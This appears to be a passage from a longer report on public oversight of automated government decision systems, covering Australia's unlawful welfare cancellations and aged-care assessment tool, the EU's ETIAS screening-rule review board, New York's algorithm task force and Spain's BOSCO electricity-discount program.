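The interviews are meant to protect people whose tasks don't suit their circumstances. Someone found unable to do the tasks returns to the Green Zone. In the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia official decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse, such as illness or domestic violence.

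Cancellation is a severe penalty for people with little money. In 2025 most single people and couples on the main unemployment payment each received between $715.10 and $836.50 a fortnight, while one estimate of the poverty line for a single adult was $978.

### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, the law required Services Australia to impose the penalty once it found a persistent failure and no reasonable excuse. The software followed the same rule, cancelling the payment as soon as an official recorded the failure.

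On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was an appropriate response to the person's failure. Suppose Priya already has two penalties. She oversleeps, misses a morning appointment and turns up that afternoon, and an official decides that oversleeping is not a reasonable excuse. Her payment had to be cancelled under the old law, but the amendment allowed the official to decide that four weeks without money was too harsh for someone who had arrived a few hours late. The government used a similar example in its explanation of the bill.

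The software did not change, so it would have cancelled Priya's payment as soon as the official recorded her failure, leaving no point at which to make the extra decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had not considered that decision themselves either. An official took part in each of these decisions, but only to decide whether there was an excuse.

The agencies did not change the software because they believed the amendment merely supported existing practice. While the bill was being drafted in April 2021, DEWR told Services Australia that the word "may" would add flexibility but that it did not want processes to change. Services Australia replied that it was "critically important" to meet and discuss the wording. The agencies met, DEWR repeated its view, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. When the Ombudsman investigated, Services Australia had no record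 of how it had settled its doubts.

A similar misunderstanding occurred inside DEWR. The policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked. The lawyers had never designed the new wording to support automated decisions, and they thought the policy team understood that wording. Each team had information that would have exposed the problem, but neither shared it.

DEWR's explanation shows that the error was probably honest, but it does not make the cancellations lawful, because officials could not remove a choice that Parliament had written into the statute, whatever they intended. The Ombudsman found the agencies' actions contrary to law.

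That finding does not establish how many people would have kept their payments under a lawful process. An official who had considered all of Priya's circumstances might still have cancelled her benefit. Because no official made such a decision in these cases, nobody can tell from the files what the outcomes would have been.

### How the fault stayed hidden

The system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, and the timeline in the Ombudsman's report confirms this figure. Elsewhere in the report, footnote mark 2 directly follows the number, so copied text can read "9642", which probably explains IDM's headline, *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*.

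| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The new discretion becomes law |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers, advising DEWR on another matter, notice the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without announcing it |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR officials brief the Ombudsman |
| 4 February 2025 | The Ombudsman announces an investigation |
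| August 2025 | The Ombudsman publishes its first report |

Both agencies had quality checks, but none compared the software with the amended statute. DEWR tested new versions of the system against its business rules. If a business rule requires cancellation when an excuse is missing, software that cancels the payment passes the test, even if the law no longer allows it. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but it assumed that the automatic cancellations did. Its agreement with DEWR required only case studies, and only when DEWR asked for them.

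An auditor could have found the fault with little work by reading the amended section and checking perhaps ten files for the point where an official considered whether to cancel. That step would have been missing from every file. As with Robodebt, a small sample would have been enough once someone asked the right legal question.

After the outside lawyers raised the problem, DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and nearly ten months to stop the cancellations. If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after the warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not decide whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when the legal position was uncertain. But it concluded that the draft advice of March 2024 gave DEWR enough reason to act, and that by waiting the department had apparently passed the risk of an unlawful decision to job seekers.

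After DEWR's head decided to pause cancellations, the system still automatically cancelled the payments of a further 45 people. These cancellations came under a different section of the law, which covers people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. DEWR paused that kind of cancellation on 24 September 2024.

DEWR told the Ombudsman about the problem almost five months after the first pause and 14 months after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have told it around July 2024. If the Ombudsman does not know that a system is faulty, it cannot advise people who complain about it and may treat each complaint as an isolated case.

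The framework had other faults. Two programming errors kept 1,165 job seekers in the Penalty Zone for too long, and the repairs introduced a third, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. A fourth error, present since 2018, moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before their capability assessments were complete. The consultancy Deloitte, which examined the system for DEWR, concluded in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

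In the 2022 Act, Parliament also required DEWR's head to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, bias, privacy and transparency. DEWR drafted one but deferred it after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would match the general framework the government was planning. More than three years after the Act, job seekers had the protection of neither framework. The Ombudsman reasonably replied that DEWR could have issued its own rules and revised them later.

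### Recommendations and compensation

The August 2025 report made seven recommendations. DEWR should not resume the cancellations until its systems complied with the law, and should finally issue the Digital Protections Framework. Together, the two agencies should:

- give staff a short guide to who does what when legislation is drafted, including who checks the automated systems;
- train decision-makers every year in administrative law;
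- continually check that the framework complies with the law;
- plan how to find and remedy errors that affect many people;
- correct harmful automation errors quickly and tell the Ombudsman about them.

The agencies accepted the recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). The recommendation for continual checks matters most to an auditor, because training and better drafting would not reveal an existing mismatch.

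In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined how the agencies were compensating people and how DEWR oversaw the private providers. According to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026), the Ombudsman found the compensation approach unfair and unreasonable, and described DEWR's oversight of inconsistent decisions by providers as poor. By then the agencies had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each, which is close to four weeks of unemployment payment at the lowest common rate in 2025. Most people therefore seem to have recovered roughly what they lost, with little compensation for consequences such as missed rent.

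The oversight of providers affects far more people than the cancellations did. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) counted a million payment suspensions under the framework in a year. A suspension can be temporary and the money restored in full, but even a short delay can be serious for someone with no savings.

DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department. The Point reported that the government also promised $44 million, mostly for "human decision-makers" who would consider people's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. In August 2026, two years after the first pause, DEWR was still publishing updates on its work to return the framework "to lawful administration". The Ombudsman's reports helped bring money and staff to the problem, but replacing the unlawful system with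 a lawful one was taking much longer than the time the unlawful system had been allowed to run after the warning.

### A visa cancelled on half a sentence

The visa investigation began with one complaint. The Department of Home Affairs had refused a protection visa to a man the Ombudsman calls Mr D, and he appealed to a tribunal. One division of the tribunal set aside the refusal and told the department to reconsider. Three months later, a second division, which was handling his family's applications, ruled that it had no jurisdiction over his case because the first division had already decided it.

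The department recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction, but not why. Its software processed the case as though Mr D had never made a valid appeal, and in October 2023 it automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay and work while he waited. The software may have applied a correct rule, but it applied it to an incomplete record.

Mr D's lawyer sent staff the tribunal's decision, so they could have corrected the mistake within days. Instead the department refused two applications for a new visa. It rejected the second because nobody had revoked the original cancellation, which he was disputing. It also told him that it could not review a decision once made and that he should stop sending new complaints. His employer had suspended him, and his family had no income for more than two months before the department granted his third application.

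The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The Ombudsman made six recommendations, including apologies, information about compensation, better recording of tribunal outcomes, and a review of the safeguards on automated decisions. The department agreed to all six.

Mr D's complaint let the Ombudsman trace an error from a tribunal's ruling to a family's lost wages, which it could not have done from statistics. But the report does not establish whether the error affected anyone else. To find out, the department could search for every visa its software cancelled after the tribunal found it had no jurisdiction, and compare each record with the tribunal's full decision.

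### The aged-care tool without an override

The Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much government-funded support older Australians receive. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and, for the Support at Home programme, another rates how urgently the person needs help. The tool is rules-based, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. About 113,150 people were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025.

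Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had no power to change either result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government had decided to remove the override before its 2024–25 budget. At that hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the assessors served if their judgement did not count. HelloCare (2026) reported that Lynda Henderson, who had served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a betrayal of the group's intentions. An email in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) shows that officials were settling "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the change took effect.

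Suppose an assessor meets a man with a fast-moving disease who can still dress himself but probably won't be able to in three months. If the tool counts only what he can do today, it will give him a low funding level. The assessor may know the funding is inadequate and still have to send him the result.

The health department defends standard results on the grounds that funding is limited and people with similar needs should get similar support. This is a serious argument. Ofqual distrusted teachers' grades in 2020 partly because some schools were more generous than others, and assessors may differ in the same way. But the department could limit overrides by requiring written reasons, and could compare how often assessors use them. If assessors in one region replaced 2 per cent of results and those in another replaced 20 per cent, someone could examine a sample from each. Repeated overrides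 for the same condition would also point to a fault in the algorithm.

Requests for review rose from about 14 a month to about 198 after the change. There were 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous system and 989 in the first five months after the change, according to David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition politician that cites evidence from officials. Publicity and the start of a new programme may explain part of the increase. Aged Care Guide reports that 92 reviews upheld the original decision and 132 changed it or set it aside, while 215 people withdrew and 102 requests had no legal standing. The decision therefore changed in 59 per cent of the cases that reached a ruling. As with the London traffic appeals, this rate cannot be applied to people who did not ask for a review.

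### What the Ombudsman found and what it did not test

The Ombudsman announced its investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), but others thought it too narrow. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) objected that the office was examining complaints about the tool but not the tool itself. MND Australia, a group for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry confined to complaints could miss the central issue.

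The report of 26 October 2026 went further than these critics had feared. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produced a result, and that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also not complied with the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on explaining automated decisions and creating a body to audit them, the Ombudsman found. The criticism about explanations is fair, but responsibility for the auditing body lies more with the government as a whole, since a health department could hardly have created one alone.

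The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce results. Experts could test this by applying the published rules to the answers from, for example, 100 completed assessments and comparing the results with the originals. If 20 differed, the published information would be missing something important. The rules might still give people too little care even if every result matched and the description was therefore complete.

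In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to revise the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reports evidence given to the Senate that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. Both accounts can be true if the department tested the questions but not the final system. Testing the questions can show whether assessors understand them and answer consistently, but not whether the resulting funding level suits the person or what happens when nobody is allowed to correct it.

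The Ombudsman's investigation also did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that the tool combines 11 separate assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, and that no studies show how well the combined results predict the services people go on to need. If each instrument were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57). Many of those errors would be too small to change anyone's funding, but nobody has measured how many are large enough to do so.

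Complaints could not have answered the question, because they are as unrepresentative as appeals. If the tool gave one person in ten too little care and another one in ten too much, those given too much would have no reason to complain, and the money spent on their extra care would not be available to those given too little. People with dementia and no family nearby may receive too little care and never tell anyone.

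Some faults are also invisible to the people they affect. Job seekers whose payments the system cancelled could not see that an official had skipped a step the law required. The Ombudsman learned of that fault when DEWR disclosed it, days before ACOSS raised similar concerns. In such cases, a legal deadline for agencies to report suspected errors in automated systems would help more than a better complaints service.

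### Restoring human judgement

The Ombudsman recommended changing the law to let assessment delegates, the officials who formally make the decisions, replace a result with their own decision when it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. HelloCare had already criticised that process in June as a modest administrative fix.

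The Ombudsman has support in Parliament. The opposition's health spokesperson, Senator Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill to restore the override, and 21 federal politicians from several parties signed a letter calling for human oversight. In November 2025, the Senate asked a committee to examine the programme and report a year later, according to the Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program*. In late November 2026, Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, although committees, like the Ombudsman, can only make recommendations.

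The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. This could help someone like the man with the fast-moving disease, if he or his family knows to ask for a review and officials interpret "exceptional" broadly. It will not help people with ordinary needs whom the algorithm has placed one level too low.

The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could measure the tool's error rate, which the Ombudsman did not do, by having clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results. Examining the tool's design and consulting the people who use it would not be enough to determine that rate.

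## The European board reviewing travel-permit screening rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) created the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), an online permit for visitors who do not need a visa. It also created an independent ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board to appraise how the system affects people's rights. The European Union arranged for this review at an earlier stage than in Australia, where the Ombudsman examined software that had already cancelled payments and visas.

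The Guidance Board first met in November 2022, but ETIAS has yet to open. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that Europe had postponed the launch indefinitely. In mid-October, Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported that there was still no date and that a 2026 launch was unlikely. The EU has promised to announce the date several months in advance, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, so ETIAS is very unlikely to have begun operating by December 2026. The Board's work so far concerns rules and plans, because ETIAS has not yet approved or refused anyone.

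### How ETIAS will check an application

Most adult visitors from more than 60 visa-free countries will fill in an online form and pay €20. The form covers identity, place of residence, education and occupation. Software will then search for the applicant in EU border and police databases, in Interpol's records of lost and stolen passports, and on the ETIAS watchlist. It will also apply the screening rules, an algorithm that compares the applicant with a set of risk indicators. The indicators describe types of people who might pose a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk.

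If nothing matches, the system will issue the permit automatically. If there is a match, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of the EU border agency Frontex, will check it. If they confirm it or remain in doubt, an ETIAS National Unit in one of the participating countries will examine the application and decide. Which? reports that most applications should take minutes, but that a decision could take up to 14 days if officials need more information and 30 if they want an interview.

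Checking a match is more useful for databases than for risk indicators. If the software confuses an applicant with a wanted person of the same name, staff can notice and correct the mistake. But a risk indicator might cover men aged 18 to 25 who live in a certain city and have only primary education. A man who fits this description matches it correctly even if he has visited Europe five times and always gone home on time, so checking the match reveals no error.

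### What the indicators may use

The European Commission first defines the risks, using evidence such as unusually high rates of overstaying in a particular group. It must review the specific risks at least every six months. The Central Unit then writes the indicators. EU law lets it combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation.

Indicators must be targeted and proportionate, and may never rest solely on a person's sex or age. They may not rest at all on information that reveals:

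- colour, race, ethnic or social origin, genetic features or language;
- political or other opinions, religion, philosophical belief or trade union membership;
- membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability or sexual orientation.

The data that the screening rules may use can reveal some of the facts they may not use. The Guidance Board devoted its first guidance note, *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*, to this problem. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* describes the note's example of Detroit, where about 80 per cent of residents are Black. An indicator that singled out Detroit would mostly affect Black Americans, although the form never asks about race. The researchers who studied US tax audits used neighbourhoods to estimate race, and a risk indicator could unintentionally do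 much the same.

Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, reports that the note treats nationality and place of residence as examples of prohibited indicators. The regulation expressly allows both, and the Board's guidance cannot override it, so the warning makes more sense when applied to particular indicators than as a blanket ban. Somebody has to examine each indicator separately, because nationality may be defensible in one combination but a substitute for ethnic origin in another.

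Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska (2022) criticise the system more broadly in *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (European Journal of Risk Regulation). They describe the algorithm as an instrument of "differential exclusion" that could harm certain groups of travellers, and ETIAS as a further part of the EU's digital surveillance of foreigners. In their view, such systematic risk scoring is part of the EU's approach to "trustworthy" AI rather than a departure from it. They also note that the EU adopted similar screening rules for visa applications in 2021, so the method will also affect travellers who need visas.

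A match with an ETIAS indicator leads only to a review by an official. This is an important safeguard, but the review itself imposes a burden. Someone travelling to a funeral in three days may miss it while waiting for a permit that officials eventually grant. How often this happens will depend on the indicators, none of which were in use when the critics wrote. *Data Protection and Machine-Learning-Supported Decision-Making at the EU Border* (2022) similarly warned that the indicators, then still undefined, might discriminate.

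### Two advisory boards

The Guidance Board does not advise the Central Unit directly. Its recommendations go to a second advisory body, the ETIAS Screening Board.

| Body | Who belongs to it | Role in the screening rules |
|---|---|---|
| Central Unit | Staff within Frontex | Writes, assesses, revises and deletes the indicators |
| Screening Board | Representatives of the National Units, Frontex and Europol, the EU police agency | Advises the Central Unit, which must consult it |
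| Guidance Board | Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer and one representative each of Frontex's Consultative Forum on fundamental rights, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) | Regularly appraises the effects on fundamental rights and advises the Screening Board |

The Screening Board must "take into consideration" the Guidance Board's recommendations when it makes its own. The articles that set up the two boards do not require the Screening Board to follow those recommendations, reply in writing or give reasons for rejecting them. If the Guidance Board advised against using city of residence in an indicator, the Screening Board could discuss the advice and still recommend keeping the city. The Central Unit would make the final decision, and the person affected might never learn of the objection.

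The Guidance Board can apply some pressure through its annual report, which must be public. But a report published the following year would come too late for travellers the indicator had already affected. A duty to publish a reasoned reply within, say, 30 days would leave the decision with the Central Unit and still show who had made it and why. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can at least ask an agency to respond by a set date.

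### What the Guidance Board can see

The Guidance Board has a right to see the Screening Board's files, and one of its members attends the Screening Board's meetings. It can also read the audits that the Central Unit must regularly carry out on the processing of applications and on the screening rules. This is better access than most advisory boards have, but the main evidence on results comes from the Central Unit, which also writes the indicators.

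The Guidance Board has no right to search ETIAS itself. The regulation reserves access for authorised staff of the Central Unit and National Units, with limited exceptions for border guards, airlines and others who need to check a permit. The Board therefore cannot draw its own random sample of applications to test whether the Central Unit's audits missed something.

The statistics that the Central Unit must publish will not fill this gap. They include the number of permits issued automatically, the number of applications that each European country processes by hand, and the number of refusals, broken down by the applicant's country. They do not have to include the number of matches for each indicator. If the rules sent 10 per cent of applicants from Detroit to manual review and 1 per cent of other American applicants, the difference would not appear in the published figures.

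The members still have the powers of their own institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, could pursue a concern outside the Board. Doing so may be more effective than a recommendation, but it depends on one member's priorities and covers data protection better than the quality of border decisions.

### Assessing indicators before and after use

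The regulation requires the Central Unit to assess each indicator before and after use, and the Guidance Board has concentrated on how the unit should do this. The Board's first annual report, summarised in Riehle's *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available* (2024), describes a year spent building its own capacity and supporting work on the screening rules, the watchlist and application procedures. In June 2025 the Board discussed the method behind the rules and the criteria for assessing indicators in advance, according to FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*. FRA reported that in April 2026 the Board discussed evaluations before and after use. These brief notices do not give the criteria, so travellers cannot tell from them how large a difference between groups would lead the Board to object.

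One way to test a proposed indicator before it is used would be to apply it to past visitors. Europe's Entry/Exit System, which completed its roll-out in April 2026, records when foreign visitors arrive and leave. Suppose the indicator matches 2,000 of them, of whom 60 overstayed, a rate of 3 per cent compared with 1 per cent for all visitors. The indicator identifies a higher-risk group, but it would also have sent 1,940 people who obeyed the rules to manual review.

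This test is limited before the launch because border records do not include education or occupation. Nobody can compare those answers with overstaying until ETIAS has collected enough forms, so the first indicators must rely more on other evidence, including reports from national authorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Visa-free travelers to the EU will undergo “risk” checks from 2023* found that Frontex planned to ask which signs border guards had used in the past. Guards have practical knowledge, but their experience is subject to the selective labels problem, as are the IRS's ordinary audit records.

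Once ETIAS is running, its own refusals could make the problem worse, because the regulation lets the Commission use abnormal refusal rates in a group as evidence of risk. For example, suppose two cities have 10,000 applicants each, and officials would refuse 1 per cent of the applications they examined from either city. If the rules send 2,000 applications from the first city to manual review and 200 from the second, officials will refuse 20 and 2. The first city will appear ten times as risky because officials examined ten times as many of its applications. Overstaying rates are better evidence because they include visitors whom no indicator matched, but they exclude people whom officials refused and who therefore never travelled.

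### Reasons for a refusal

In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor announced a further guidance note from the Board, on the right to an effective judicial remedy. According to *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025), the note covers the duty to give applicants clear reasons and access to their files, and to be open about algorithmic profiling. By late December national authorities and EU agencies were examining the note, but this does not show they had changed their procedures.

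The guidance addresses a weakness in the regulation. Applicants can appeal against a refusal, but Derave and colleagues point out that a National Unit apparently has to name only the ground for refusing, not explain it. The gardener will not know what to dispute if he learns only that he poses an "illegal immigration risk", but if he also learns that an indicator based on his age, education and city prompted the review, he can send proof of his earlier trips and of the job waiting for him at home.

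### Unfinished preparations

Creating the Guidance Board early has not ensured that the other safeguards are ready. In its progress report for April to September 2025, quoted by Statewatch, Frontex warned of a growing risk that ETIAS would lack its data-protection impact assessment and related documents. Frontex partly blamed the Commission, which had not issued legal guidance due in 2024. The Board can draw attention to such gaps, but its mandate does not allow it to postpone the launch.

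Statewatch reports that eu-LISA, the agency developing ETIAS, has announced that the system may use AI. It also reports that the EU's AI Act exempts EU information systems operating before 2 August 2027 from its requirements until at least the end of 2030. A model that learned from past decisions would be harder to assess than a fixed list of indicators. Statewatch argues that a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on airline passenger data rules out using AI to identify risk criteria, because people could not effectively challenge the result. A Belgian human-rights group has also brought a case over Belgium's implementation of ETIAS, and as a result the same court has been asked whether the definition of a security risk is too broad.

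### Independence and closeness

The Guidance Board depends for practical support on Frontex, the agency whose indicators it appraises. Frontex pays for the Board's meetings, holds them on its premises and provides the secretariat. Its Fundamental Rights Office also helped define the Board's mandate and rules of procedure, according to *The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*. Anita Danka, from that office, is the Board's deputy chair, according to Frontex's list of members.

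Frontex does not control the board's membership, however. Three of the five seats belong to outside institutions, and the Consultative Forum's representative works for the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation. Sebastian Hümmeler, elected chair in November 2024, comes from Germany's federal data-protection authority. The board is more independent than an internal review, though a secretariat can still influence a part-time board by preparing its papers and deciding which problems to raise first.

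There is also a good case for keeping the Board close to the people who write the rules. In October 2024 FRA joined a workshop on the method for the screening rules, a meeting of Screening Board members, and a working group on risk screening, according to FRA's *Setting up ETIAS and fundamental rights considerations* (2024). It attended as a member of the Guidance Board, so it could object while the rules were still in draft, which the statisticians whom the Royal Statistical Society offered to Ofqual in 2020 could not do.

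The disadvantage will come after the launch, when members who helped shape the method must judge whether it worked. They may be slow to find fault with criteria they discussed for years. A separate team with access to a random sample of applications could make that assessment, so the Guidance Board could concentrate on new indicators before the Central Unit uses them.

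## Disputes over access in New York, Spain and the European Union

The board that reviews Europe's travel-permit rules can read files about the rules but cannot search the applications those rules will affect. Other reviewers have struggled to get even more limited access. A New York City task force on automated decisions never received a list of the systems it had to study. In Spain, a transparency organisation spent years in court trying to see the code of one program.

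### What each level of access can reveal

Suppose a city licenses taxi drivers. By law, a driver convicted of dangerous driving in the past five years cannot renew a licence, and the licensing authority uses a program that refuses such renewals automatically. An auditor might have any of six levels of access:

| What the auditor obtains | An error it could expose | Why the level above it in this table would miss the error |
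|---|---|---|
| A list of systems | The authority automates refusals although no law permits it | With no list, the auditor may not know that the program exists |
| Documentation | The written rule bars drivers for seven years instead of five | A list gives little more than a name and a purpose |
| Decision records | The written rule is correct, but the program refused drivers convicted six years ago | Documents describe what the program should do |
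| The chance to submit test cases | The program refuses an invented driver with a foreign licence but approves one who is otherwise identical | Real drivers differ in many ways at once, so records may not isolate the cause |
| Source code | One instruction refuses anyone born on 29 February | Nobody thought to test that date |
| A working copy with data | The conviction file lacks the dates of 300 old convictions, and the program counts a missing date as recent | The code shows what happens when a date is missing, but not that any are |

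An auditor can check a very simple program with test cases alone, because 12 yes-or-no inputs have only 4,096 possible combinations. Forty inputs have about 1.1 trillion, which would take 35 years to test at a thousand a second, so the auditor has to read the code to find an instruction that rarely takes effect. The code of a machine-learning system may reveal much less, because the system's behaviour depends on numbers it has calculated from past data.

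A working copy also helps to correct wrong decisions. The auditor could fill in the 300 missing dates, rerun those renewals and identify the drivers who should have kept their licences, perhaps 210 of them, so that the authority could contact them.

More technical access isn't always more useful. A written description of the system would have been enough to expose the income averaging in Robodebt, and a few case files would have been enough to expose Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations. An auditor should be able to start with whatever is likely to answer the question and demand more if that is not enough.

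### New York's task force

Local Law 49 of 2018 required New York's mayor to convene a task force on automated decision systems, which it defined as algorithms "used to make or assist in making decisions". The task force had to recommend how the city should explain such decisions, test them for unequal effects on different groups and inform the public about the systems. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed it that May. The 17 members and three co-chairs were volunteers, including academics, campaigners and officials from agencies that used such systems. All three co-chairs worked for the city.

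The law gave the task force no power to demand information. It also exempted disclosures that would break other laws, interfere with police work, compromise public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. An agency that did not want to describe a system could therefore cite any of these exemptions, and the task force's members had no means of checking whether it applied.

In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019), two academics on the task force complained that the city had "not identified even a single system" after almost a year. The day before the hearing, the city had suggested that it might provide two examples, but did not say when. The task force had also been developing "ADS Cards", forms for agencies to fill in with specific details about a system, but the city made it abandon them for reasons the two members did not know.

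The city had cited privacy and security. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that both mattered but argued that nobody could weigh them "in the abstract", without basic facts about a system and the particular harm that disclosure might cause. They were right at least about a list of systems, because the name and purpose of a program that ranks buildings for fire inspections would reveal nobody's personal data, though details of how it ranks them might be sensitive. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the council to give the task force legal authority to demand information if the city would not cooperate. At a public forum on 30 April 2019, task force members confirmed that they still had no list, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a New York privacy group.

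By the time it published its report in November, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments, after agreeing on a procedure for legal review. The report attributes part of the difficulty to the law's broad definition of an automated decision system, which could cover a spreadsheet or an internet search. Some members feared that such a broad definition would distract the city from the systems that mattered, while others feared that a narrower one would exclude important systems.

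One member rejected the idea that the definition had been an obstacle. In a statement quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, the member argued that a tool's context and purpose should determine whether it counted. On this view, a spreadsheet that ranks landlords for inspection belongs on the list, but one that adds up the cost of stationery does not. An agency could apply this test by starting with the decisions it makes about people and firms, then recording the software that contributes to each. A partial list was also clearly possible, because the AI Now Institute, a research centre whose co-founder sat on the task force, had published its own in April.

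The report recommended a central body to guide agencies. The agencies would identify their own highest-priority systems, report on them where the law allowed, and assess them for unequal effects. Some members wanted the central body to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, and the report did not include those powers. It also did not specify how much of an old system an agency should archive, so an agency could prevent an audit of a past decision by keeping too little of the system, without refusing anyone access.

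In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley, called the failure to learn which tools the city was using "very problematic". That December the AI Now Institute published a critical account of the process, *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019).

### New York after 2019

The city then created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) warned that the officer had no guarantee of getting a complete list either, and that the post had no budget yet. Mayor Eric Adams discontinued the post in 2022 when he merged the city's technology offices, according to the politics magazine City & State (2023).

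Another law, Local Law 35 of 2021, requires an annual report on the algorithmic tools that agencies use. The fourth report (NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, 2026) lists more tools, from more agencies, than any earlier one. This is an improvement on 2019, when the task force saw only four examples, but the agencies decide what to report.

New York's State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, is an elected official outside the city government who can audit its agencies. In 2023 he published an audit of how four of them governed AI: the police, the education department, the children's services agency and the Department of Buildings. He found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". The Department of Buildings, a regulator, is an example of how a list of AI uses can be incomplete even if nobody hides anything. It requires the façades of buildings over six storeys to be inspected every five years. The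 Forum, a local newspaper, reported that inspectors could use AI to look for defects, in addition to any hands-on inspection, but did not have to tell the department when they did. If the software regularly missed one kind of crack, the department would not know which buildings to check again.

In November 2025 the City Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of three bills. City & State (2025) described it as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of algorithms. According to the New York City Council (2025), the act creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to audit and monitor agencies' tools and investigate complaints from the public. The package also provides for citywide standards on fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. The office must publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before use. The list will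 be helpful, but it is not an inventory because it could omit older tools and any that an agency failed to mention.

The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said in July that work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions, but by late August it had announced nothing more, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

DiNapoli published a follow-up audit on 27 August 2026. The city had started assessing risks and had issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, but it had only partly implemented each of his three recommendations from 2023. It still had no complete inventory, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the technology office had not yet developed requirements for approving AI tools, or procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. Eight years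 after Local Law 49, the city had not reached the first level of access for its own systems. The new office could change this if agencies must answer its questions and it checks their answers against contracts and software purchases.

### Spain's electricity-discount program

The Spanish dispute concerned the source code of BOSCO, a program belonging to Spain's ministry for the ecological transition. BOSCO checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025* explains that it determines whether an applicant is a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer.

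Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing the discount to people who were entitled to it, including some widowed pensioners and some large families. The law offers the discount to people with certain pensions and, separately, to people with low incomes. If the program checks the type of pension first and stops when a widow's pension is not on the list, it will refuse widowed pensioners whose incomes are low enough to qualify.

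Civio found such faults by comparing documents about the program with the law, without seeing the code. But it could not use the documents to rule out further faults or prove that the ministry had correctly repaired the known ones, so it also asked for the code.

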